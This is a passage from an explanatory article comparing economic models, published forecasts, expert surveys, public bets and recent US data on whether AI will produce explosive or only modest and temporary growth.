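Bayesian Investor, a blogger, accepts most of the model but expects faster change, with growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. The paper's data end between 2017 and 2023, before most of the recent progress in AI. Earlier machines each did one job, whereas recent systems can apply what they learn in one task to others, so a century of slow automation may be a poor guide to the future.

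Jones and Tonetti name several tasks that people seem likely to keep for decades, including rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires. On this view, software that learns is no longer the main obstacle to useful robots, and the remaining work is mostly ordinary hardware engineering.

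The blogger's other claim, that the elasticity stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links, is only partly right. If energy, land or copper becomes the scarcest input, the same formula applies to it, and a low elasticity still limits output. These limits might loosen sooner than a shortage of workers would, though, because people can build more power stations and mines but cannot quickly double the number of workers.

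Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, questions the model's assumption that new ideas improve machines at every task by the same percentage. In practice, the tasks that slow production are expensive, so firms have strong reasons to aim research at them. This is a serious objection, but firms have always had that incentive, and the historical automation rate already includes the results. The case for faster automation is stronger if AI makes this research cheaper.

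Coey also suggests that AI could change the research equation, for example by helping scientists find and combine earlier work, which would raise φ. The slow simulation is very close to the threshold. Raising φ from −2 to −1.8 would lift Φ from 0.95 to about 1.02, enough for an explosion. But with feedback only slightly above one and growth starting at 2 percent, the blow-up would be more than two thousand years away under the simple hyperbolic equation. Faster population growth or automation would bring it forward, but how far the economy ends up above the threshold matters much more than whether it crosses it.

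A third suggestion is that people could work with machines on tasks the model treats as purely human. The model assumes that better computers never make people better at these tasks. If AI tools made nurses and teachers 2 percent more productive every year, long-run growth would be about 2 percent instead of half a percent, even if people always kept those jobs.

### Why another model gets growth above 20 percent

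Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has built a model called GATE that gives a much more dramatic result. According to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), economic growth in the model can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires AI that can do about 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

Weak links limit growth in GATE too, but less than in Jones and Tonetti's model, because GATE's default setting corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6 rather than 0.3. Automation is also much faster in GATE, because investors spend heavily on chips and better AI, and each new chip adds to the supply of AI workers.

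An equation from Jones and Tonetti's model gives a rough idea of which difference matters more. As long as capital's share of income stays constant, automation adds the following to the growth of output per worker:

growth from automation = x / (1 − σ)

Here x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that switch to machines each year. If 30 percent of them switched within five years, x would be about 7 percent.

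| Speed of automation | Added growth with σ = 0.3 | Added growth with σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 percent of remaining tasks a year | 2.4 points | 4.3 points |
| 30 percent of remaining tasks in five years | 10 points | 18 points |

Most of the gap between the two models seems to come from how fast AI takes over tasks. Changing only that speed multiplies the effect of automation on growth by about four, while changing only the elasticity less than doubles it. The models also differ in other ways.

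The comparison also shows that even growth of 20 percent can come from a level effect, if the gain arrives within a few years.

Potlogea and Ho tried to make GATE less extreme by adding three obstacles: AI developers capture only part of the value they create, investors are unsure how much AI will be able to automate, and displaced workers cannot move to other tasks. With all three, growth still reaches 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks and becomes explosive around full automation.

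GATE's prediction for AI investment fits the facts badly, though. It implies that the best level in 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. The announced plans for Stargate, the data-centre project in which OpenAI is a partner, total $500 billion. Even when the model includes the first two obstacles, the best level is still about 15 percent of world output. Potlogea and Ho think this is some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they accept that investors may see problems that the model leaves out.

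Investment on this scale makes automation fast in GATE, so the model implies slower growth if actual spending is far lower. Potlogea and Ho themselves consider its default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. GATE could overstate growth because it leaves out the time firms take to adopt technology and the robots needed for manual work. But it also leaves out ordinary TFP growth and does not allow AI to improve its own software explosively, both of which could make growth faster than it forecasts.

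The broader literature has a similar pattern. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, found that growth models often predict explosive growth by default once AI can do most or all human work. With realistic numbers, this holds even if ideas do not produce increasing returns and new investment takes time. They identify three separate routes to such growth:

- AI workers do research as well as production, so each increase in output also brings more ideas.
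- The AI workforce simply grows very fast, which is enough even without more ideas.
- Firms automate many tasks within a short period, which gives a large but temporary boost.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but they do not think the evidence justifies high confidence. The agreement among models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them assume machines that can do nearly everything people do, and the main dispute is whether such machines are coming.

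### Several conditions at once

In September 2026 the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas criticised predictions by AI company leaders and researchers that growth will soon exceed 10 percent a year, arguing that several assumptions would all have to hold. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, a short notice of their article, calls growth that fast in advanced economies "extremely unlikely over the next 10-15 years".

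The models of Davidson, Jones and Tonetti, and Epoch AI rest on several demanding assumptions. AI has to become able to do nearly all essential work, including physical work, and firms have to hand that work over within years instead of decades. Three further conditions get less attention in the simulations.

AI workers would have to be cheap. According to Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a page on Erdil and Besiroglu's review, it is very uncertain how much computing power an AI system would need to replace a worker, and how much robots would add to the cost. The price of chips could also rise sharply if firms everywhere ordered AI workers at once. But computing hardware is very likely to keep getting cheaper for a given performance, so a system that costs too much at first may become affordable within a few years. In that case, high costs would only delay fast growth.

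Energy, materials and construction would also have to expand with the machines. An economy growing by 20 percent a year doubles in under four years, and a large power line or mine can take longer than that to plan and build. Robots could speed up construction, and AI could find ways to use less energy. But the first robots would have to come from existing factories and run on existing power supplies, so the early years might be the slowest.

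Finally, governments have to allow the automation. Erdil and Besiroglu treat regulation as one of the main uncertainties. Licensing rules could keep people in medicine, law or transport long after machines could do the work, and a task reserved for people by law limits output just as much as one that is hard to automate. But a country with such rules would fall behind others, giving its government a strong reason to change them. That pressure might take years to have an effect, and it would be weaker if all the large economies had similar rules.

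Requiring all these conditions at once lowers the odds considerably. If five conditions were independent and each had a 60 percent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all five would be only about 8 percent. Multiplying the separate probabilities makes fast growth look less likely than it is, however, because the conditions are related. A cheap general-purpose robot, for example, would help with physical work, construction and mining at the same time. A condition that is almost certain to hold also barely lowers the combined probability.

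Someone can rule out double-digit growth for the next fifteen years and still expect growth to explode later. In the fast simulation in Jones's slides, income eventually becomes infinite, but growth passes 10 percent only about sixteen years after the start.

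## Which of the three claims does each AI forecast make?

Most published estimates of AI's economic effect predict higher output, with growth returning to roughly its old rate once firms have adopted the technology. Economists and AI experts who answered a large survey expect slightly faster growth that lasts until at least 2050. Predictions that growth will exceed 10 percent or keep rising come mainly from people in the AI industry.

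### Acemoglu's formula

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the most cautious of the well-known estimates in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He relied on a result called Hulten's theorem. If a task accounts for 1 percent of the economy and becomes 10 percent cheaper, the whole economy becomes about 0.1 percent more productive. To estimate the effect of AI, one needs the share of the economy's tasks that AI will change and the average cost saving on them:

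TFP gain = exposed share of GDP × share of that worth automating × saving in labour costs × labour's share of costs

The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the numbers that Acemoglu used:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

AI therefore changes 4.6 percent of the economy's work and makes it about 14 percent cheaper, which raises TFP by 0.66 percent over ten years. Output rises by more than TFP because firms also invest more. According to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, Acemoglu expects GDP to be 1.1 to 1.6 percent higher after ten years.

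Acemoglu's formula gives a change in level. The ten years come from a separate assumption about how long adoption takes, and the gain stops once firms have switched all the tasks worth switching. AI would then resemble the light bulb in *Generative AI at the crossroads*, which stopped boosting growth once everyone had one. That paper contrasts light bulbs with technologies whose effects last longer, and treats AI's effect on innovation as a crucial open question. Acemoglu's formula leaves out that effect because it covers only the production of existing goods and services.

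### Why Aghion and Bunel get ten times as much

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put larger numbers into the same formula.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of GDP | 20 percent | 60 percent | 3.0 |
| Share of that worth automating | 23 percent | 50 percent | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs | 27 percent | 40 percent | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5 percent | 57 percent | 1.07 |
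| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66 percent | 6.8 percent | about 10 |

No single input explains the gap. Each is at most three times as large as Acemoglu's, but the formula multiplies them together.

Aghion and Bunel's strongest argument is about the second input, Acemoglu's 23 percent. That figure comes from a study of the share of computer vision tasks worth automating at the prices of the time. Computing costs have been falling by about 22 percent a year, and at that pace the share would reach about 50 percent within ten years.

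Aghion and Bunel's estimate of the exposed share is weaker because it comes from a study that looked at the abilities each job requires instead of its individual tasks, and didn't weight tasks by their share of GDP. Other studies put the exposed share at just under 20 percent. Aghion and Bunel estimate the cost saving by averaging three experiments, including one in which programmers gained 56 percent. Acemoglu left that experiment out because the task was so narrow.

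Aghion and Bunel estimate 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year across all the values they consider plausible. The bottom of this range matches Acemoglu's estimate. The experiments behind the cost savings tested tools from 2023 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about systems that can complete long pieces of work alone.

Aghion and Bunel made a second estimate by assuming that AI will match an earlier technology boom. Electricity raised European productivity growth by 1.3 percentage points in the 1920s, and computers raised American growth by 0.8 points from 1996 to 2007. Aghion and Bunel call such a boost transitory. They also expect AI to raise growth permanently by helping people find new ideas, but they do not estimate by how much. In the semi-endogenous theory, a single improvement in research tools would not raise growth permanently, so AI would have to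 keep making research more productive.

### Penn Wharton: a boost that fades

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, shows most clearly how a level effect unfolds. Its paper by Arnon, *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, adds to Acemoglu's formula an adoption path based on how computers, the internet and cloud computing spread through workplaces.

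| Date | Points that AI adds to annual TFP growth |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.01 |
| 2027 | 0.09 |
| 2030 | 0.18 |
| 2032 (the peak) | 0.2 |
| End of the 2030s | about 0.1 |
| After adoption is complete | just under 0.04 |

GDP is forecast to be 1.5 percent higher in 2035 than it would have been without AI, nearly 3 percent higher in 2055 and 3.7 percent higher in 2075. AI would therefore add about 0.15 percentage points to annual growth in the first decade, 0.07 points in the next two decades and less than 0.04 points after that.

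The last 0.04 points are a true growth effect, but AI does not keep improving in this calculation. Industries that use a lot of AI, such as software, already had faster TFP growth than others, and Arnon expects AI to increase their share of the economy. For example, if TFP grows by 2 percent a year in those industries and 0.5 percent elsewhere, moving 2.5 percent of the economy from the slow group to the fast one raises total TFP growth by almost 0.04 points.

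Even this small effect is doubtful. According to the weak-links argument, industries that improve quickly can shrink as a share of spending, as computers have since 2000, and the shift would lower growth slightly. Either way, the effect is far too small to find in GDP data, since an extra 0.04 points of growth a year would make people only 2 percent richer after fifty years.

Arnon's exposed share of GDP is 40 percent, twice Acemoglu's, although both use the same ratings of tasks. Acemoglu left out the category of tasks of which AI could do between 50 and 90 percent, reading its score as 50 percent, while Arnon included it at 70 percent. An even wider definition of exposure raises Arnon's estimated gain by 2075 from 3.7 to only 4.4 percent. The estimate leaves out new products and any effect of AI on research, so it provides little evidence about whether growth could accelerate.

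### The OECD and Goldman Sachs

The OECD study *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* applies Acemoglu's approach industry by industry to the G7 countries. It estimates that AI will add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years in the most exposed countries. The study's three scenarios differ in how quickly firms adopt AI, according to a summary by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025).

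Over ten years, those rates would raise output per worker by about 4 to 14 percent. The estimate doesn't extend beyond that, but by the same logic, faster adoption would bring forward gains that would otherwise come in later decades. A higher growth rate over the ten years therefore doesn't necessarily mean a larger final gain.

Goldman Sachs expects AI to raise American labour productivity and GDP by 15 percent in total, provided that investment keeps pace, according to *Goldman sees significant economic upside from AI adoption*. The bank assumes that AI will eventually automate 25 percent of all work tasks, more than five times Acemoglu's 4.6 percent, and expects workers to move into new tasks as AI frees their time. Fortune (2025) reported that the bank has also forecast a 7 percent rise in world GDP at full adoption.

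Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* divides the 15 percent by ten to get 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year for ten years. With compounding, the addition is 1.4 points. Both figures are for a period of widespread adoption. In the same article, the bank expects AI to add only 0.4 points to American GDP growth by 2034.

Goldman Sachs' *What is the US economy's potential growth rate?* gives an even more modest forecast for the whole economy, with potential growth averaging 2.1 percent from 2025 to 2029 and 2.3 percent in the early 2030s. Adding 1.5 points to a 2 percent baseline would give 3.5 percent, well above the bank's forecast. Fortune reported that the bank expected AI's boost to begin in 2027 and continue through the late 2030s, which fits a long but temporary rise in growth.

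According to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?*, the CBO baseline already includes 0.1 percentage points a year of TFP growth from AI. That is close to the cautious end of the forecasts.

### Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030

The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, which the AI company Anthropic published in September 2026, cover almost the whole range of published estimates. In the table, "tasks" means work that people did before AI.

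| In January 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks done with AI | 4 percent | 12 percent | 30 percent |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35 percent | 57 percent | 123 percent |
| GDP above the no-AI path | 1.6 percent | 8.3 percent | 32.4 percent |
| Average addition to growth since 2024 | 0.3 points | 1.3 points | 4.7 points |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
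| Addition to growth in that year | 0.4 points | 3.4 points | 13.4 points |

In the extreme scenario, nearly half of the total gain comes in the last twelve months, because the model multiplies three quantities that rise together: the share of tasks AI can do, how widely people use it for those tasks, and how much it helps each time. The next table shows the paper's curves year by year. The gain per use is in logarithms, where 0.8 means that productivity more than doubles, and the last column is the product of the other three.

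| Start of year | Tasks AI can do | Share of those done with AI | Gain per use | Average gain across all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 19 percent | 14 percent | 0.50 | 0.013 |
| 2028 | 29 percent | 25 percent | 0.60 | 0.045 |
| 2029 | 41 percent | 42 percent | 0.70 | 0.119 |
| 2030 | 50 percent | 60 percent | 0.80 | 0.240 |

Growth accelerates in this scenario because Korinek and colleagues chose curves that steepen before 2030. Output does not feed back into better AI. The first two curves also have ceilings, since AI can do at most all cognitive work (62 percent of tasks) and adoption can't exceed 100 percent. If all three curves continued past 2030, the yearly increase in the last column would peak during 2030 and be about 45 percent smaller four years later.

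Korinek and colleagues stop their forecast at 2030 largely because their model leaves out robots, which could open up the remaining 38 percent of tasks to automation. The model also leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, so it can't produce a growth explosion like those in long-run theory. It therefore can't show whether growth of 15.4 percent in 2030 would be the start of an explosion or the peak of a temporary boom.

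The size of the gain also depends on how quickly the economy can supply more capital. In the extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 21 to 43 percent above the no-AI path, depending on that assumption alone. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the public version, reports that some economists who reviewed the model thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated effects already visible in the data, and more than one thought the model underestimated how much AI could speed up technological progress.

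### What economists and AI experts expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked people for their own forecasts of American growth. Their final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours, and a small fraction of the invited experts completed it.

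Each person first gave an overall forecast, then one each for scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and costs no more than they do. The table shows the median forecast for average annual GDP growth over five years and combines the two groups of AI professionals.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2045–49, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI progress | 2045–49, rapid AI progress |
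|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 percent | 2.5 percent | 3.3 percent | 3.5 percent |
| AI experts | 2.5 percent | 3.0 percent | 3.7 percent | 5.3 percent |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 percent | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 4.0 percent |
| Public | 2.4 percent | 2.8 percent | 3.5 percent | 4.5 percent |

In the official baselines, growth slows to about 1.7 percent in the long run as the labour force stops growing. Economists whose overall forecast is 2.5 percent for the late 2040s are therefore predicting about 0.8 points of extra growth, twenty years after AI began to spread, although their forecast is close to the 2.4 percent average from 2021 to 2025. This is closer to a growth effect than to a one-time gain, but a long series of separate gains would look the same.

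If AI progresses rapidly, the economists expect growth to rise to a higher rate and then barely change. The AI experts expect it to rise from 3.7 to 5.3 percent, which is the closest any forecast in the survey comes to accelerating growth. That 5.3 percent is still only about a third of the final-year rate in Anthropic's extreme scenario.

Economists on average gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance and the moderate one 47 percent, so most of them expect AI to improve a great deal. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about long-run growth came less from different views of AI progress than from different views of what a given level of AI would do to the economy. Economists who expected little extra growth pointed to the decades that firms took to make full use of electricity and computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

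The uncertainty around these medians is wide. With rapid progress, the median economist gave a one in ten chance that growth in the late 2040s would be below 1 percent and a one in ten chance that it would be above 7 percent. The sample over-represents younger and European economists, though reweighting it to correct for this changed the results little.

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults, asking what AI would be able to do by 2030 and how much people would use it, then put the answers into their model. The median result was growth of 5.3 percent in the year to 2030, about twice what the public predicted when Karger and colleagues asked about growth directly. Either people don't connect their views about AI to their views about the economy, or they expect obstacles that the model leaves out.

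### Amodei, Aschenbrenner and Musk

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described growth of 20 percent a year in developing countries as a dream to aim for. He attributed half of that growth to better economic decisions made with AI and half to the spread of new technologies. Poor countries would partly be catching up, so even growth that fast would not show that the most advanced economies could match it. In May 2025 he described to the news site Axios a possible future with growth of 10 percent a year and a fifth of people out of work. In neither case did he say when growth would reach that rate or how long it would last.

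Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that AI able to automate all human labour could raise growth to 30 percent a year or more, and possibly double output several times in a single year. He compared this to the Industrial Revolution, when growth moved to a much higher rate. Two doublings in a year would be growth of 300 percent, so his range includes both a very large step up in the growth rate and continued acceleration.

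Elon Musk made the clearest claim of acceleration. In December 2025 he wrote on X that double-digit growth would come within 12 to 18 months, which means by June 2027, and that triple-digit growth was possible in about five years. He did not say which country or statistic he meant. He argued that growth should follow the amount of intelligence at work in the economy. The same reasoning applied to transistors would have wrongly predicted enormous growth since the 1970s.

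### The bet on 15 percent growth

In August 2026, five people made a bet on this disagreement, and *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the exact terms. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 in total on fast growth. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it.

The fast-growth side wins if American real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above its previous peak. The previous peak is the highest level in any quarter that ended at least a year earlier. Measuring from the peak means that a rebound from a recession doesn't count as fast growth. The result depends on the BEA's official figures, and the population includes only human beings, even if official statistics one day count AI systems.

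At odds of four to one, the fast-growth side breaks even if it has a 20 percent chance of winning. Presumably that side thinks its chance is higher and the other side thinks it is lower. The fast-growth side would also win its money when most people were much richer and an extra dollar mattered less, which is a reason for it to want better odds.

The bet tests how fast growth gets, whatever the cause. The fast-growth side could win because of a one-year burst of adoption, even if growth then fell back to 2 percent. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, output per person would rise by about 16 percent in a year, and the fast-growth side would win on the data for early 2030. But if growth jumped to 10 percent and stayed there for six years, output per person would rise by 77 percent and the fast-growth side would still lose.

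An older bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, quoted in *Explosive Growth Bet*, has a higher threshold and a longer time frame. Barnett wins if, in any year before 2043, world output or energy use exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30 percent.

### The forecasts on a common basis

To compare the forecasts, each needs converting into an addition to annual GDP growth. The estimate by Aghion and Bunel takes three steps:

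1. A TFP gain of 6.8 percent over ten years is ln(1.068)/10, or 0.66 points a year.
2. Higher TFP leads to more investment. With labour earning 60 percent of income, dividing by 0.6 gives 1.1 points of GDP growth a year.
3. Compounded over ten years, 1.1 points a year raises GDP by about 12 percent.

The second step is approximate. In Anthropic's substantial and extreme scenarios, GDP rises by more than twice as much as TFP, because machines that replace workers need a lot of extra capital. In Arnon's forecast, GDP rises only as much as TFP. Allowing for investment in the usual way would raise his 1.5 percent to about 2.5 percent.

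The table compares the survey's forecasts with official baselines of 2.0 percent growth in the late 2020s and 1.7 percent in the late 2040s, with an assumed smooth change in between. Some of the difference between these forecasts and the baselines may have nothing to do with AI. The table compares the public predictions with an assumed growth rate of 2 percent without AI.

| Forecast | Measure | Period | Gain in GDP | Points added to annual growth | Growth afterwards |
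|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US TFP and GDP | Ten years | 1.1 to 1.6 percent | 0.1 to 0.2 | Returns to the old rate |
| Arnon | US TFP and GDP | To 2035 | 1.5 percent | 0.15 | Almost returns to the old rate |
| CBO | US TFP | To 2036 | 1.7 percent | 0.2 | Not given |
| Filippucci and colleagues | Labour productivity, most exposed G7 countries | Ten years | 4 to 14 percent | 0.4 to 1.3 | Not given |
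| Aghion and Bunel | TFP, rich countries | Ten years | 12 percent | 1.1 | Returns to the old rate unless AI speeds up research |
| Goldman Sachs, full adoption | US labour productivity | Ten years | 15 percent | 1.4 | Boost fades after adoption |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | US GDP | 2024 to 2030 | 1.6 percent | 0.3 | Not modelled |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | US GDP | 2024 to 2030 | 8.3 percent | 1.3 | Not modelled |
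| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | US GDP | 2024 to 2030 | 32.4 percent | 4.7 | Not modelled |
| Economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues | US GDP | To 2050 | 17 percent | 0.5, later 0.8 | Still higher in the late 2040s |
| AI experts in the same survey, rapid AI progress | US GDP | To 2050 | 90 percent | 1.7, later 3.6 | Still rising in the late 2040s |
| Amodei's remark to Axios | Economic growth | No date | Not given | 8 | Not given |
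| Aschenbrenner | Economic growth | Once AI can do all human labour | Not given | 28 or more | Stays far higher or keeps rising |
| Musk | Economic growth | By mid-2027, then about 2030 | Not given | 8 or more, later 98 or more | Keeps rising |

### Figures that are easy to misread

The most serious mistake is to confuse a ten-year gain with a yearly rate. Aghion and Bunel's 6.8 percent is a ten-year total, and reading it as annual growth would turn a moderate forecast into an extraordinary one. The same confusion can also make a disagreement look smaller than it is. Potlogea and Ho contrast Acemoglu's gain of less than 2 percent over ten years with predictions of growth above 30 percent a year. These numbers seem to differ by a factor of 15. Expressed as additions to annual growth, they are less than 0.2 percentage points and about 28 percentage points, which differ by a factor of at least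 140.

The word "growth" can confuse readers even in careful work. Arnon calls AI's yearly contributions "growth effects", although nearly all of them are temporary and add up to a change in level. A reader looking in his article for a growth effect in the economists' usual sense could easily pick the peak of 0.2 points instead of the lasting 0.04.

The size of a percentage increase also depends on what it is compared with. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32 percent above the no-AI path, 40 percent above its mid-2026 level and 49 percent above its 2024 level. Only the first figure measures the effect of AI.

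Anthropic describes growth of 15 percent a year in the extreme scenario as "leading the economy to double in size every 4.5 years". The technical paper notes that this would happen only if the rate lasted. Its model ends when growth reaches 15 percent, so it doesn't show whether the rate would last.

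## Do the data to late 2026 show faster growth, and how long would it take to know?

Output per hour in the United States has grown faster since 2019 than it did in the 2010s, but the pickup began before firms had generative AI, which writes text and computer code. GDP growth over the past year has been ordinary. If AI is adding a percentage point to annual growth, the official figures could easily take a decade to show it.

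### The latest figures

Real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is how much output would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so output rose about 1.1 percent in those three months. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the fastest since 2020, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

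One strong quarter is weak evidence. The chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) has growth at 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and at 0.2 percent two quarters later. For the last quarter of 2026, Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"*, reports a running estimate of 2.9 percent. Longer periods are more informative:

| Growth, percent a year | Before 2019 | Since 2019 | Year to the third quarter of 2026 |
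|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | 2.0 (2004–2019) | 2.4 (to 2025) | about 2.2 |
| Output per hour, businesses outside farming | 1.5 (2007–2019) | 2.3 | 2.4 |

With the population barely growing, 2.2 percent total growth is close to 2 percent per person, the usual American rate. Productivity has improved more clearly. Output per hour is now about 5 percent higher than if it had kept growing at 1.5 percent a year. But productivity growth of 2.3 percent is almost the same as the 2.2 percent average since 1947, and slower than in the computer boom. So far the improvement looks like a return to normal after a poor decade.

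The figures also change after publication. Within a month, the BEA raised its estimate of third-quarter growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, and the BLS then raised its estimate of productivity growth from 3.6 to 4.9 percent. *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 1.5 percent, which the BEA later revised to 2.2. These revisions are about as large as the effect many forecasters expect from AI.

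The BLS release shows a larger gain for corporations outside finance, where output per hour rose by 5.0 percent over the year and profits per unit of output rose by 18.7 percent. These companies produce most of the output of nonfarm businesses, yet productivity across all nonfarm businesses rose by only 2.4 percent. Both productivity figures can be right only if productivity fell in the remaining businesses, so the BLS may well revise one of them.

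### Building data centres and using AI

A data centre raises GDP while people are building it, before anyone has used it to do anything. GDP adds up spending and then subtracts imports:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

Suppose a company spends $100 million on an American data centre, and $60 million of that buys chips and other equipment made abroad. Investment rises by $100 million and imports rise by $60 million, so GDP rises by $40 million, the value of the work done in America. Subtracting imports only removes foreign equipment that was already counted as investment, so buying it does not reduce GDP.

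In the third quarter, American consumer spending and private fixed investment together grew at an annual rate of 5.8 percent, faster than GDP, which grew at 4.3 percent. Imports rose faster than in the previous quarter and exports fell. A Chinese news report on a Federal Reserve staff paper, 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), puts planned data-centre investment at more than $1 trillion and notes that imports offset part of the boost from that investment.

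Construction adds to growth only while spending on it keeps rising. In an economy of about $32 trillion, if yearly data-centre spending rose by $200 billion and 60 percent of the increase went on imports, it would add a quarter of a percentage point to growth. If spending stayed at the new level the following year, it would add nothing to that year's growth, and if it fell, it would lower growth.

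GDP also counts replacement equipment in full as investment. If chips become obsolete after five years, a company has to keep buying new ones just to maintain its computing capacity. Net domestic product, which subtracts worn-out and obsolete capital, would show a smaller gain from the boom.

Using AI also brings gains, for example when an insurance office handles more claims with the same staff. Unlike construction spending, these gains can continue after the building stops, but they are harder to find. Highfill and Samuels (2026) point out in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* that no line in the American national accounts identifies AI, so economists have to estimate its effect indirectly.

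### A small effect, or half of productivity growth?

In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI has so far had a small effect on total productivity and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all, but the researchers still expect large and lasting effects eventually. Their analysis mostly dates from June 2026, so it misses the strong third quarter, although one quarter would hardly overturn their conclusions.

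A study led from Imperial College London and other universities seems to find the opposite. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, argue that AI is already visible in American productivity. They add two contributions from software for 2017 to 2024:

- Software industries make up about 6 percent of the businesses in the study, and their TFP grew by 5.6 percent a year. This contributed 0.37 percentage points to annual productivity growth.
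- Firms throughout the economy used more software per hour of work. Software capital earned about 7 percent of income and grew by nearly 10 percent a year relative to hours, which contributed another 0.67 points.

Together these make up about half of the 2 percent annual growth in output per hour. The total includes finished programs and software research, which by the study's estimate accounted for 45 percent of all American business research spending in 2022.

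The studies differ mainly in what they count. Bontadini and colleagues treat all software, from payroll programs to chatbots, as a reflection of AI. Their period begins in 2017, when Google researchers published the design behind today's language models, but ChatGPT did not appear until late 2022. Carollo and colleagues study the effect of generative AI, which firms could not buy until after most of the growth that Bontadini and colleagues report.

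The study's own figures for earlier years weaken its conclusion:

| | 2012–2017 | 2017–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour, percent a year | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Contribution of software, percentage points | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Software's share of growth | half | half |

Software accounted for half of productivity growth before modern language models existed, so its half share in the later period is poor evidence of an AI effect. The rise in its contribution from 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points is more interesting, and some of it may come from the machine learning that technology firms were using before ChatGPT. Bontadini and colleagues acknowledge that linking the rise to advances in AI would take further research.

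They are more persuasive about why AI could show up in growth data sooner than earlier technologies did. Steam engines added only about 0.01 percentage points to annual British growth between 1760 and 1800, because few were in use. Software is already a large industry with customers everywhere, so an improvement in it adds more to growth from the start.

The study projects that AI could add as much as one percentage point a year to American productivity growth in the long run, and about 0.3 points in Europe. This effect is on the growth rate, and it lasts only while the industries that produce software, designs and other knowledge keep improving faster than the rest of the economy. For example, suppose those industries make up 15 percent of the economy, their TFP grows 2.5 points faster than elsewhere and labour earns 60 percent of income. The direct contribution is 0.15 × 2.5, or about 0.4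 points. Firms also install more of the improved products, which adds 0.15 × 2.5 / 0.6, or about 0.6 points.

Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) described a $400 bet between Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, who is optimistic about AI, and Robert Gordon. Brynjolfsson wins if output per hour in businesses outside farming grows by more than 1.8 percent a year on average during the 2020s. It has grown by an average of 2.3 percent a year for nearly seven years, so Gordon can win only if it averages less than 1 percent a year for the rest of the decade. Brynjolfsson could therefore win mostly because of growth that generative AI did not cause, and people could easily credit AI with that growth.

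### How long would a change take to show?

Recessions and recoveries make growth vary from year to year. The standard deviation, σ, measures how far a typical year lies from the average. Averaging over n years reduces the uncertainty to σ/√n, called the standard error. Economists usually want a difference of at least two standard errors before they treat it as more than chance. If growth steps up by d points, the number of years needed is:

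n = (2σ / d)²

With σ at 2 points, a step of one point takes 16 years.

An acceleration needs a different test, because the question is whether growth is still rising. One fits a straight line to the yearly growth rates and checks whether its slope is above zero. If the rate rises by b points every year, the slope reaches two standard errors when:

n(n² − 1) = 12 (2σ / b)²

With σ at 2 and b at 0.2, this takes about 17 years.

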